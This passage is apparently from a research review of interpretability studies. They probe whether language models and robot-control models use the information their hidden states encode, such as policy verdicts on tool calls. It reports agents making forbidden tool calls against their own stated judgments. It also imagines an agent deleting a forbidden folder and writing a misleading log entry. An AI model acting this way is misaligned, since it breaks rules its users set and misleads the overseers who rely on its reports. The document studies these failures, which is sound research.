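The readout and the interventions also used different vectors. The probe found a direction that predicts whether a call is permitted, while the edits used gradients of the model's verdict. The results above don't show what would have happened if Chen and colleagues had pushed action states along the probe's direction, or along the difference between the average permitted and average forbidden states.

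Other experiments give little basis for guessing whether a different direction would have worked. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions, from a discriminant that adjusts for variation within each class to the plain difference between class means. They held side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On that evidence, steering with the probe's weights might have failed where steering with the mean difference would have worked.

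*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference separated the cases best, but it steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probe directions, each trained on one type of conflict between instructions, steered much better, with a peak score of 0.53 compared with 0.16 for the mean difference. So Chen and colleagues would have had to try both kinds of direction. A null result from either would have been more direct evidence about the readable information than the null result from the judgment gradient is.

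### Judging and acting in one run

In the comparison above, Chen and colleagues edit the judgment prompt and the action prompt separately. They also put both stages into one text, where the model receives a safety judgment, fixed as BLOCK, and then a request for its final action. They add the judgment direction just before the word BLOCK and measure how the action margin changes later in the text. Because the word is fixed, the edit can't work by changing the written verdict.

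This test also uses a random direction for comparison. It is a fairer comparison than the action gradient because, like the tested direction, it was not chosen to move the action. Both vectors are as long as the distance between the action states that follow a written BLOCK and a written ALLOW, so the edits are not far out of scale. The table gives safe-oriented effects.

| Model | Effect on judgment | Effect on later action | Random direction's effect on later action | Action direction, added at the action request |
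|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.2 | 0.0009 | −0.0004 | 0.044 |
| Gemma | 18.7 | −0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.212 |
| Mistral | 6.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.094 |

The judgment direction moved the judgment toward BLOCK in all 60 cases in every model, but its effect on the later action was indistinguishable from the random direction's. The confidence intervals allow a judgment-specific effect of up to 6.3% of the action direction's effect in Qwen, 0.4% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. Qwen's interval only just includes zero.

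This is the best evidence in the study, although the toy model shows how a variable that the model uses could still give such a result. The positive control also has a weakness, because the action direction is added at the action request, right before the call, while the judgment direction is added at an earlier token. The control's success shows that the experiment can detect a change to the action, but not that an edit at the earlier token could cause one. A better control would add, at the earlier token, the gradient of the action margin with respect to the hidden state there. If even that had no effect, nothing stored at that token would matter much once the word BLOCK was in the context, and we could learn little from the judgment direction's failure.

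Random directions also need care as controls, because they can have effects of their own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers the events in generated stories, and at one strength a single random direction changed the rate of the target event by 6.6 percentage points. In the shared run here, random edits moved Gemma's judgment by 1.1 toward ALLOW. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) compared each of three interventions on tool decisions with 59 random directions of the same size. None of the 59 had as large an effect as the chosen direction, so p = 1/60. Testing 59 random directions in this experiment would show how widely their effects on the later action vary, and where the judgment direction's effect falls in that range.

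### Swapping whole states

Chen and colleagues also replaced the entire hidden state just before the judgment with the state from the matching scenario where the policy differed. They did this in both directions for 60 pairs, making 120 swaps per model. The swaps barely changed later action preferences when they kept the written judgment fixed.

But the swaps barely changed the judgments either. On average, they moved the judgment margin toward the other scenario's margin by 0.016 in Qwen, which is compatible with zero, and by 0.06 and 0.41 in the other two models. The gradient edits had moved it by 4 to 19. The verdict flipped in 10 of 120 swaps in Mistral, one in Qwen and none in Gemma.

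This makes the null result for action much less informative. If the swapped state doesn't determine the judgment, then swapping it without changing the action can't show that the model's actions don't depend on its judgment. The likely explanation is that the swap changes only one token position at one layer, leaving the policy text available at earlier positions. Attention in later layers can retrieve information from that text again and restore the original judgment.

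Another limitation is that the swaps replaced states at earlier positions, while the probe found the policy's verdict in states at the end of the action prompt. Replacing those later states, either with the policy text intact or with the earlier positions swapped too, would test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

In the ten Mistral swaps that flipped the verdict, the action margin moved by 0.135 in the matching direction when Chen and colleagues wrote the new verdict into the text before asking for the action. When the verdict stayed the same, the effect was −0.0007.

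### A written verdict

Chen and colleagues also tested how much of that effect the written word could account for. They inserted either "Safety judgment: BLOCK" or "Safety judgment: ALLOW" before the action request, regardless of which verdict the model would have generated. Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW made the action preference safer by 0.152 in Mistral, 0.132 in Qwen and 0.099 in Gemma. The effect of 0.135 in Mistral after a flipped verdict is close to the 0.152 that the word alone produces.

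These effects are 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as those of the purpose-built action direction in the first table, so the models' action preferences are quite sensitive to a safety judgment given as text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast, in which transplanted reasoning text redirected an agent's moves much more than edits to its hidden states did.

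Chen and colleagues suggest that a written judgment acts as a new input when the model computes its action, whereas the internal variables that produced the judgment do not play the same role. The data fit this explanation, but they could also reflect the fact that text is a much larger intervention than a hidden-state edit. A written word adds tokens that every later position can read at every layer, while a hidden-state edit changes one position from one layer onward. The model may also treat "BLOCK" as an instruction from whoever wrote the prompt, without connecting it to its own assessment of the policy.

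### Overlap between the two sets of directions

Judging and acting could be linked through several directions, and a single judgment direction could miss that link. Chen and colleagues therefore summarised the gradients for each task with 16 perpendicular directions, which span a *subspace*. The overlap between the two subspaces is the sum of squared dot products between their directions, divided by 16. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces have an expected overlap of 16/d, or about 0.3% in these models.

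The overlaps ranged from 0.87% in Mistral at layer 24 to 7.13% in Gemma at layer 48. Noise in the estimates only partly explains why they fall short of 100%. Chen and colleagues split the training scenarios in half and built each subspace once from each half. The two judgment subspaces overlapped by 47% to 53% and the two action subspaces by 42% to 55%, but the judgment and action subspaces overlapped with each other by only 1.7% to 4.7%.

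They then split the action direction into the part inside the judgment subspace and the part perpendicular to it, rescaled both to full length, and tested each. In Mistral at layer 24, the perpendicular part had about the same effect as the full direction (0.0240 compared with 0.0238). This is unsurprising, because the judgment subspace has only 16 of the 5,120 dimensions and the action direction lies mostly outside it, so removing the part inside hardly changes the direction.

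In Mistral, the part of the direction inside the judgment subspace had an effect of 0.0113, nearly half that of the full direction. In Qwen at layer 32 it had about 9% of the perpendicular part's effect, and in Gemma at layer 32 about 14%. For a random 16-dimensional subspace, the gradient approximation predicts about 5.6%. So at least in Mistral, some of the directions that influence the verdict also influence the action, and the average gradient used in the main test does not capture them well. Gemma's 7.13% also means little, because the action direction had almost no effect at that layer in this test.

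Adding the action direction to Gemma's judgment prompts at layer 32 moved the verdict by 4.4 toward ALLOW, with the same sign in all 60 cases. Since the direction also makes the safe call more likely, it isn't simply a direction for caution. It probably changes something narrower than respect for the policy, such as a preference for a particular tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* includes a control that would help test this. It compares each steering direction with one built only to raise the score of the target tool's name. Near the last layer, the name-raising direction did at least as well, but in middle layers the steering direction switched more calls.

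### A scored preference is not a tool call

These experiments don't run any tools. They measure the difference between the scores of two tool calls that the researchers wrote, and the model might not have written either call on its own.

Scoring candidate answers and letting a model generate freely can give very different results. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied whether small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. The failed call had a probability of 0.54 when scored against three other candidates, but under greedy decoding the models reproduced it exactly in only 19% of cases. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap on questions about who holds an office. Scoring candidates gave rates of 61% to 81%, and free generation gave 1% to 15%. Their models had no instruction training, so some of that gap may come from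 answers in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues could, with very little extra work, let the model write its call and check which tool it names.

It would also give the number of decisions that changed, not just the average shift in a margin. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, one edit at the last prompt token changed the generated call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs across eight models, while random vectors did so in at most 3 of 210. As the edit grew stronger, the hidden state changed smoothly but the call flipped at a single point. Shifts of 0.05 to 0.10 per token may therefore flip many calls or none, depending on how far the margins started from zero.

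An action direction can change a tool call without improving it. In Li and Li's experiments, one intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but of the 93 previously correct decisions it acted on, it made 52 wrong.

Other studies have found that models act against their stated judgments when they make the choice themselves. *Mind the GAP* (2026) records six frontier models refusing in text while making the forbidden tool call, and Tang et al. (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, report that agents often execute actions whose risks they know. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, sampled 32 choices per scenario from a fixed menu and compared the majority choice with the same model's view of what a person in that situation should do. OLMo-3-7B chose the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the screened scenarios.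 Qwen2.5-7B and two other models showed no gap large enough for the test to detect, with the detection limit set by a positive control for each model. Chen and colleagues used none of these models, so the results don't conflict with theirs, but they are a reason not to generalise from Gemma's 60 out of 60.

### Which conclusions survive

Two of the findings are well supported. First, a probe on the hidden state just before the model chooses a tool can decode whether the policy permits a call, even in scenario families absent from its training data. Second, an edit that strongly changes the stated verdict has very little effect on the scored tool preference when the written verdict stays fixed. The second result holds in three model families and over a range of edit strengths, so steering an agent's safety judgments may not make its actions safer.

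The experiments leave open whether these models use the information that the probe reads, because no edit changed that information at the action position. They therefore don't establish the stronger claim that the models represent the policy's verdict but don't use it to choose an action. Chen and colleagues don't quite make that claim. They write that judgment and action "remain causally coupled", and the effect of a written BLOCK supports this.

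The paper's explanation of the failures also needs more support. It attributes the disconnect to weak coupling between the variables that control judgment and those that control action. But the judgment direction had just as weak an effect on action in cases where the model did not both judge correctly and prefer the forbidden call. In Mistral at layer 24, that effect was 0.0007 in the 35 cases with the disconnect and −0.0003 in the other 25. Weak coupling in both groups can't by itself explain why the model prefers the forbidden call in one and not in the other. The action direction's effect did differ, at 0.024 in the cases with the disconnect and 0.118 in the rest, so the relevant difference between the groups may lie in what controls action.

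## Further tests with hidden constraints, grid worlds, gambles and robots

The tool-choice experiment by Chen and colleagues did not settle whether editing the information a probe reads would change a model's action. Five other studies from 2026 bear on that question. In each, a probe decodes information that should matter for a choice, but the choice seems to depend on it weakly or not at all. The settings range from everyday questions to robot arms, and some of the studies provide much stronger evidence than others.

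### Constraints that nobody states

Suppose someone who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used 100 scenarios of this kind to find out whether models miss the constraint or represent it without applying it. They wrote four versions of each scenario:

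- *Active*: the constraint applies, but the prompt doesn't state it.
- *Removed*: the constraint no longer applies, but the tempting cue (the short distance) remains.
- *Explicit*: the Active prompt plus a sentence that states the constraint.
- *Salience control*: the Active prompt plus a neutral sentence of similar length.

The Removed version identifies models that give the cautious answer whether or not caution is needed. Llama-4, for example, got 79.2% of Active prompts right but only 50.5% of Removed ones. Qwen3-14B scored about 76% on both and 94.4% on Explicit prompts.

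Li and colleagues tested four conditions on two open-weight models. They read the hidden state and measured the model's preference at the last token of the prompt. The preference is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong one, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

| Condition | What it measures | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probe's accuracy at telling Active from Removed prompts | above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
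| Symmetry | Difference in probe accuracy between the two versions | within 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's reading and the preference | above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair, Active prompts | Change in preference after patching in the Explicit prompt's state | above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, Removed prompts | The same | within 1 nat | −0.84 | +0.03 |

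A shift of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590, while a shift of −0.07 lowers them by 7%.

Li and colleagues say a model has a *conditional activation bottleneck* if it meets the knowledge, symmetry and repair conditions but fails the routing condition. Qwen3-14B fits this definition. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't, because the repair failed, yet they call it the "textbook routing failure". Their definition is sounder than this label, because when a repair fails, the researchers may have edited the wrong place or measured the wrong thing.

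Li and colleagues probably measured GPT-OSS-20B's preference too early, at the end of the prompt, because this model normally reasons in writing before it answers. Its unpatched preference averaged 0.49 nats on Active prompts and 0.05 on Removed ones, which is close to even odds, although it answers 76.5% and 86.8% of them correctly. Okcu and colleagues, who studied the same model in a grid world, found that before any reasoning it gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.34, compared with 0.92 over the last quarter of its reasoning. Li and colleagues don't report the preference on unpatched Explicit prompts. If that was also near zero, a patch from those prompts had almost nothing to transfer.

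The successful repair in Qwen3-14B is also hard to interpret. The constraint applies in both Active and Explicit prompts, so copying a state from one to the other doesn't change the property that the probe reads. Copying an Explicit state into a Removed prompt does change that property, but moved the preference by only 0.84 nats. Li and colleagues count this small effect as a sign of precision. But if the model used the information in that state about whether the constraint applies, this swap should have changed its answer.

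The patch may have a large effect on Active prompts because it transfers the answer rather than the constraint. It replaces the whole state about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the state may already encode the model's upcoming answer. If so, the patch should also have changed the answers to Removed prompts a lot, unless large shifts in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Li and colleagues mention a control that shuffles the source prompts, which could help distinguish these explanations, but report no results for it.

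### What the constraint probe and the routing score measure

The labels for the knowledge condition record which of two texts the model received. Li and colleagues used a grouped split, but the probe could still succeed by detecting a phrase that recurs in Removed prompts. They report no text-only classifier for comparison. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy reached 87.5% by layer 4 and never exceeded 88.0%, the pattern that a cue in the wording would produce.

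Accuracy at layer 0 was 59.5% in Qwen3-14B and 56.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Layer 0 is probably the embedding, since the list of layers has one more entry than each model has transformer layers. Scores above 50% there suggest that the prompts don't all end in the same token.

The routing score has a more basic flaw. Qwen3-14B's average preference was positive on both Active and Removed prompts, which suggests that Li and colleagues always measured it toward the correct answer for each version. Suppose a model uses the constraint perfectly, favouring driving by 5 nats when the car has to be there and walking by 5 nats when it doesn't. Its preference for the correct answer is +5 in both versions, while the probe's reading is high in one and low in the other. The preference and the reading therefore have zero correlation across versions, and the model fails the routing test despite using the constraint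 perfectly.

A better score would compare the probe's reading with the model's preference for the answer that respects the constraint, whether or not that answer is correct. With the existing score, the correlation at GPT-OSS-20B's best layer for routing was 0.302, just above the 0.30 threshold, although Li and colleagues describe it as below.

Changing the text had a large effect. Li and colleagues tested ten models with four prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or a list of preconditions. On average, these raised accuracy on Active prompts by only 1 to 4 points and lowered it on Removed prompts by 42 to 48. The models mentioned the constraint in 84% to 96% of their responses, often when it no longer applied. Mentioning the constraint was correlated with giving the answer that respects it, but the strategies also changed other parts of the reasoning, so the mention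 may not have been the cause.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

In the grid-world study, Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a 9×9 text map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. The prompt included the whole map at every step, and the model reasoned in writing before choosing one of four moves. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

The researchers wanted to know how well the model's moves fitted the information in its hidden states. They trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability for each possible state of the game, which the researchers call the model's belief. They also estimated how much the model values each state by finding the values that best explain its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

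The *belief-action gap* combines the two estimates:

gap = max over all moves m of E[g(state after m)] − E[g(state after the chosen move)]

Here g is the estimated value of a state, and E is the average over possible current states, weighted by the decoded belief. In an example from Okcu and colleagues, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. A gap of zero means that no other move had a higher expected value under the decoded belief.

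The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. The decoded belief became less precise after reasoning, with the position probe's accuracy on new states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

But a vaguer belief can shrink the gap even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose moving right is worth 2 more than moving up in one state and 2 less in another, the two states are equally common, and the agent always moves up. If the probe always identifies the state, the gap is 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, an average of 1. If the probe can't distinguish the states, the two moves have the same expected value, and the gap is always 0.

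Okcu and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem. *Expected local regret* compares the chosen move with the best move in each possible state, then averages the losses. In the example, it averages 1 with either probe. In the real data, regret fell from 0.681 to 0.582, about half as much as the gap did. On states that the probes had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. Much of the drop in the gap may therefore come from the probes losing precision.

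Errors in the estimated values can also make a move look inconsistent with the model's belief. These values predicted only 29.2% of moves from new states before the model reasoned, barely more than the 25% expected from random guessing, and 45.2% afterward.

Three errors look like more direct evidence of unused information. In each, the agent walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked. However, they asked in a separate run, and the question may have led the model to extract a fact it hadn't extracted when choosing the move.

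### Editing the reasoning and editing the states

To test what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to choose. They first changed the text by combining one decision's prompt with the reasoning from another. The move that went with the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that went with the prompt.

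The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. This switched the choice every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

They then edited the hidden states of the last tokens of reasoning, up to 12 of them, with much weaker results.

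| Edit | Cases with the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Swap in a few dimensions from another decision's states | 0% |
| Swap in another decision's complete states, at the best layer tested | 20.8% |

The readout at this site predicted how decisive the model was, meaning how concentrated its probabilities were on one move. The rank correlation was 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Steering was meant to change which move the model chose, and it did no better than chance. Decisiveness doesn't depend on which move the model favors, so a model that is 95% certain of going left is as decisive as one that is 95% certain of going right. The failed edits therefore don't show whether the model uses the information about decisiveness. No edit targeted the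 decoded position, key or door.

The steering test also had no positive control, since the researchers knew of no direction that reliably steers this model. The full swap shows that edits at this site can sometimes redirect the move. Its modest success rate is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information there, because later layers could still access the earlier reasoning, as they could the policy text in Chen and colleagues' swaps. Transplanting a chain of thought, by contrast, replaces that reasoning entirely.

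Okcu and colleagues say only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action. They don't conclude that the model fails to use the represented information.

### Gambles with open and settled losses

Behavioural economists have found that people take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, a pattern called the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between open and settled outcomes and whether that representation affects its bets.

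Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open. They computed the average layer-18 state for settled outcomes minus the average for open ones, using 756 pairs. This direction ranked the settled version higher in 91.1% of validation pairs, in 80.6% of the 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment decision, and in nine of 12 such pairs written by another language model. The labels again describe the prompt, so the direction may represent a broad contrast between open and closed matters, as Walsh and Barkett acknowledge.

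They then added the direction to the state at the final token while Gemma chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive strengths push toward "settled" and negative ones toward "open".

| Strength | −50 | +50 | +75 | +100 | +150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in wager (francs) | +11.8 | +7.2 | +8.2 | +15.2 | +12.8 |
| Mean change in risk level | +0.094 | +0.013 | −0.025 | −0.050 | −0.080 |

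The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly whichever way the researchers pushed, so the direction doesn't seem to control them. Risk levels fell steadily as the push moved from "open" to "settled", as they would if the direction had a small effect. By chance alone, five independent results would line up in perfect order, rising or falling, about once in 60 times. But the pattern may still be chance, because Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals and could compare answers for only about three-quarters of the 648 prompts.

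### A positive control that barely moved

Walsh and Barkett also asked Gemma to classify each scenario as realised or paper, to check that steering along the direction could change something. At a strength of +100, the share of "realised" answers rose from 14.0% to 19.8%, and at −100 it fell to 12.0%. Both changes have the expected sign but are small, so even strong steering may not change the model's representation of realisation status in a form that later layers can use. If so, its failure to change wagers shows little about whether the model uses realisation status.

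The control also has problems. It used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Gemma was also bad at the task, with an accuracy of 52.0% without steering. It recognised only 16.9% of the settled outcomes, so it may be unable to put the distinction into words even though a simple readout can detect it.

Some of the pushes may have been too weak. On the prompts about bets and investments, the settled and open versions differed by 137 units along the direction. If the steering strengths are in the same units, a push of 50 is only about a third of that difference. If 50 is too weak in either direction, noise would determine the sign of the effects of both 50 and −50. Weak steering could therefore explain the null result, although Walsh and Barkett argue that it can't, because −50 should then have at least reversed the effect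 of the positive pushes.

A useful benchmark would be how much Gemma's wager changes when the prompt itself changes from open to settled. If it hardly changes, Gemma makes little use of the distinction in its bets, and steering along even an accurate direction should have little effect. If it changes a lot, that change is the effect a successful edit should reproduce. Walsh and Barkett calculated the differences in wager and risk level within each pair of prompts, but report only that they barely correlate with the pair's difference along the direction (0.072 for wager and 0.001 for risk level).

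They limit the null result to the one model, layer and token position they tested. They still think the most plausible explanation is that the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but is not connected to the computation that sets the wager. The weak control leaves that explanation untested.

### Danger signals in a navigation robot

The remaining two studies concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a goal or instruction into a robot's movements. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on recordings of a robot travelling along pavements.

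Linear probes predicted danger, meaning that a collision risk followed in the recording, with about 74% accuracy at every depth, including the layer that feeds the part of the model that produces movements. Yet on dangerous frames, the model's planned path came within an average of 0.305 metres of the nearest obstacle, about half the robot's width. Wang and colleagues conclude that the danger signal is "unused, not absent".

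They then trained the model to act on danger. For each training frame, they checked how close the robot came to an obstacle over roughly the next second. They taught the model to slow down and turn away if this distance fell below 0.3 metres, and to stop if it fell below 0.15 metres. An earlier training stage taught it to keep further from people than from objects. That stage alone slightly increased near-collisions, but after both stages the number fell from 2,460 to 334 of the 4,902 test frames.

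This is good evidence that the original training failed to produce safe behaviour and that more suitable training can. It doesn't rule out that the original model used the danger signal, because Wang and colleagues never edited the hidden states. The original model did avoid obstacles to some extent, and when Wang and colleagues increased a pedestrian's visual contrast, it took a wider detour around the pedestrian. Some of the information the danger probe reads could have contributed to those detours.

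The 74% accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline. Dangerous frames were a small minority of the training data. If the probe's test set had a similar balance, always guessing "safe" could have scored higher.

The training also doesn't show that the model learned to use the signal it already had, because it changed small add-on weights inside the network, which may have created new features. A version trained without the danger-based targets still reduced near-collisions to 1,336, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Erasing the danger signal from the states of both the original and the trained model would test the explanation. If training connected an unused signal to action, near-collisions should rise in the trained model and stay the same in the original.

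### Changing a robot arm's instructions

In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They kept the camera image and the arm's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from picking up a black bowl to picking up a ramekin. They counted the action as different if the change was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rephrasing an instruction. A new target that affected the action no more than rephrasing did would therefore count as different in 5% of cases.

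Across 600 pairs, the figure was 6.8% (confidence interval 4.8% to 8.8%). Changing the target had barely more effect than rephrasing the same instruction. The same test gave 42.7% for Octo, another robot model, so the test can detect a response to the target. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA's action stayed within the normal range for rephrasing in 91.0% of cases, which suggests that the action depends mostly on the scene.

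To test whether the arm starts with the same movement for either target and turns toward the right one later, Jin and colleagues ran 300 pairs for 20 steps with a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for similar tasks. The arm approached the new target in 69.7% of runs with the new instruction and 79.7% of runs with the original instruction.

Probes on OpenVLA's hidden states recovered the target perfectly, but they did equally well when the model received only the text, so they may have been decoding only the object's name. Jin and colleagues addressed this by using instructions that don't name the target, such as picking up the object to the right of the black bowl. The decoded target changed correctly in all 180 test pairs with the right image, compared with 59.4% with no image and 65.6% with shuffled images. The hidden states therefore contain information about the target that depends on both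 the instruction and the scene. However, the model's action changed in only 9.4% of the same pairs.

The researchers also tried activation patching on 100 pairs of instructions that name their targets. At layer 16, they copied hidden states from the run with the new instruction into the run with the original one, which changed 7.0% of actions. Changing the instruction itself had changed only 8.0%, so the patch could hardly have done more, and little can be learned from its small effect.

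Changing the instruction is a more informative test than the patch because it alters the information about the target at every layer and token position, leaving no copy of the old instruction for later layers to use. The probes confirm that the decoded target changes, but the action mostly doesn't. Of the five studies, this comes closest to showing that a model makes little use of decodable information, at least for these scenes and over these short periods. It doesn't show where in the network the information stops having an effect. The 95% threshold may also miss a small effect, since the size of the action change distinguished new targets from rephrasings with an AUROC of 0.573.

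Jin and colleagues conclude only that there is a gap in behaviour between the information available and the action. They say that neither the probes nor the preliminary patching establishes that the part of the model that produces actions ignores the target.

### The five studies compared

Only Walsh and Barkett steered along the same direction they used for the readout. The other studies edited a different property, replaced whole states, or did not edit the original model's states.

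| Study | Information decoded | Intervention | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether an unstated constraint applies, from two versions of a prompt | Patch in the last token's state from a prompt that states the constraint | +6.38 nats in Qwen3-14B, −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B | The patched state affects Qwen's answer; the GPT-OSS result is uninformative |
| Okcu and colleagues | State of the game; decisiveness | Steer toward a move; swap 12 tokens' states; change the reasoning text | 3.6%, same as random; 20.8%; much larger effects | Text controls the move more than these edits do; use of the decoded information remains untested |
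| Walsh and Barkett | Whether an outcome is open or settled | Steer along the readout's direction | No consistent change in wagers; positive control barely moved | This edit doesn't control wagers; use of the distinction remains open |
| Wang and colleagues | Approaching danger | Train the model to slow down, turn or stop | Near-collisions fell from 2,460 to 334 | Training can produce avoidance; the original model's use of the signal remains untested |
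| Jin and colleagues | Target of an instruction | Change the instruction; patch layer 16 | 6.8% of actions changed; patching changed 7.0% in a smaller sample | The target has little effect on OpenVLA's actions in these scenes |

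## What would show that information is represented but not used

To show that a model represents a risk but doesn't use it to choose an action, a study needs a good probe, an edit that doesn't change the action, and the right variable to test.

### The action and a reason against it

A probe trained to predict the unsafe action can't show that the model leaves information unused. It can predict the action only from something that helps cause it or correlates with a cause. The model may use everything the probe detects, and shortly before the action, the probe may be detecting the model's decision to act.

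To show that a model represents information but doesn't use it, we need to find a variable other than the action itself, such as whether a rule forbids the action, that is present in the hidden state and should have changed the action but didn't. Whether it should have depends on a standard from outside the model, such as the rule. The sentence encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained carried information about tense, but leaving it unused wasn't a failure because they didn't need it.

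A probe trained to predict a model's choice may instead detect what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two sets of probes on the same hidden states, taken while a model reasoned about several candidate answers. The answer probes predicted the final answer, and the mention probes predicted which candidate the model was about to mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned its first wrong candidate, the mention probes identified that candidate in 96.6% of cases, while the answer probes identified the final answer in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. One token before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, the answer probes were right in 85.7% of cases, so a high score can simply reflect the next word. In Qwen3-8B, with a different task and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to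 predict than the next mention.

### Five situations behind one mistake

Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder although a policy forbids it. The information about the policy could be in any of these situations:

- *Absent*: the hidden states contain nothing about the policy when the agent chooses, perhaps because it never opened the policy file.
- *Present and unused*: a probe can decode that the policy forbids the deletion, but the agent would choose the same way if its hidden states held the opposite.
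- *Used but outweighed*: the policy makes deletion less likely, but an urgent request to free up space has a larger effect.
- *Used for another output*: the policy affects what the agent writes, such as its answer when someone asks whether the deletion is allowed, but not whether it deletes the folder.
- *Used only once written out*: the policy changes the choice if the agent first writes that the deletion is forbidden, but not otherwise.

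A simple formula shows how easily outweighed information can pass for unused information:

log odds of deleting = t − w·r

Here r is 1 if the policy forbids the deletion and 0 if it doesn't, w is the weight the agent gives to the policy, and t is the pull of the task. If t = 5 and w = 2, the agent deletes a forbidden folder with probability 95% and a permitted one with probability 99%. Under greedy decoding it deletes both, so someone who only counted deletions would conclude that w is zero. If t = 1, the same weight lowers the probability of deletion from 73% to 27%. A researcher can therefore look for weak use by recording log odds or by repeating the test on tasks with less pull.

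Use can be harder to recognise when a model uses information for an output other than the one being measured. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that true beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive, but its behaviour will differ greatly depending on the aim. An agent might use its information about the policy to write a misleading log entry after deleting the folder. Erasing the information would change the log entry but not the deletion, so a researcher who measured only deletions would call the information unused and miss the misleading entry, which is the more worrying behaviour.

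An experiment that holds the text fixed can support only the claim that the model doesn't use the information through routes that bypass the text. The information may still affect the action by changing what the model writes. For example, the state swaps by Chen and colleagues barely affected Mistral's action preference unless the written verdict changed too.

### Conditions for the claim

To establish that information is present and unused, a study has to show that:

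1. a probe decodes the variable better than shuffled labels and the prompt's wording can explain;
2. the variable is decodable at the position and time of the choice, including in the cases where the model chose wrongly;
3. an intervention changes this variable completely and leaves other variables alone;
4. the intervention also covers other routes from the information to the action;
5. a positive control at the same site does change the action;
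6. any effect on the action is too small to matter;
7. something else accounts for the action.

The second condition matters because a probe can score well on average and still miss the risk in the scenarios where the model acts unsafely. Suppose a probe detects the risk in 900 of 1,000 risky scenarios, and the model acts unsafely in 100. If those are the 100 scenarios that the probe gets wrong, the model may not have represented the risk when it acted unsafely. Researchers should therefore report the probe's score on the unsafe cases separately. Timing also matters, because a score from the end of the prompt is weak evidence of what an agent represents when it makes its choice 500 tokens later, after reading several files.

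A poor probe score doesn't prove that information is absent. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the hidden states, and their probe recovered it even at a tenth of full strength. The probe can therefore detect signals of that kind, but the model might store the answer in some other form.

### A complete and selective edit

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses probes to define the required intervention. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property, so Harding uses accurate probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it. The intervention must lower the confidence with which every plausible stand-in predicts the property, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Canby and colleagues' completeness and selectivity scores measure how well an intervention meets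 these two requirements. No experiment can check every probe or every property, so Harding suggests training a sample of several probes per property and controlling for the properties that appear in plausible explanations of the behaviour.

The output also has to get worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has changed the tense, and the result doesn't show how the model uses number.

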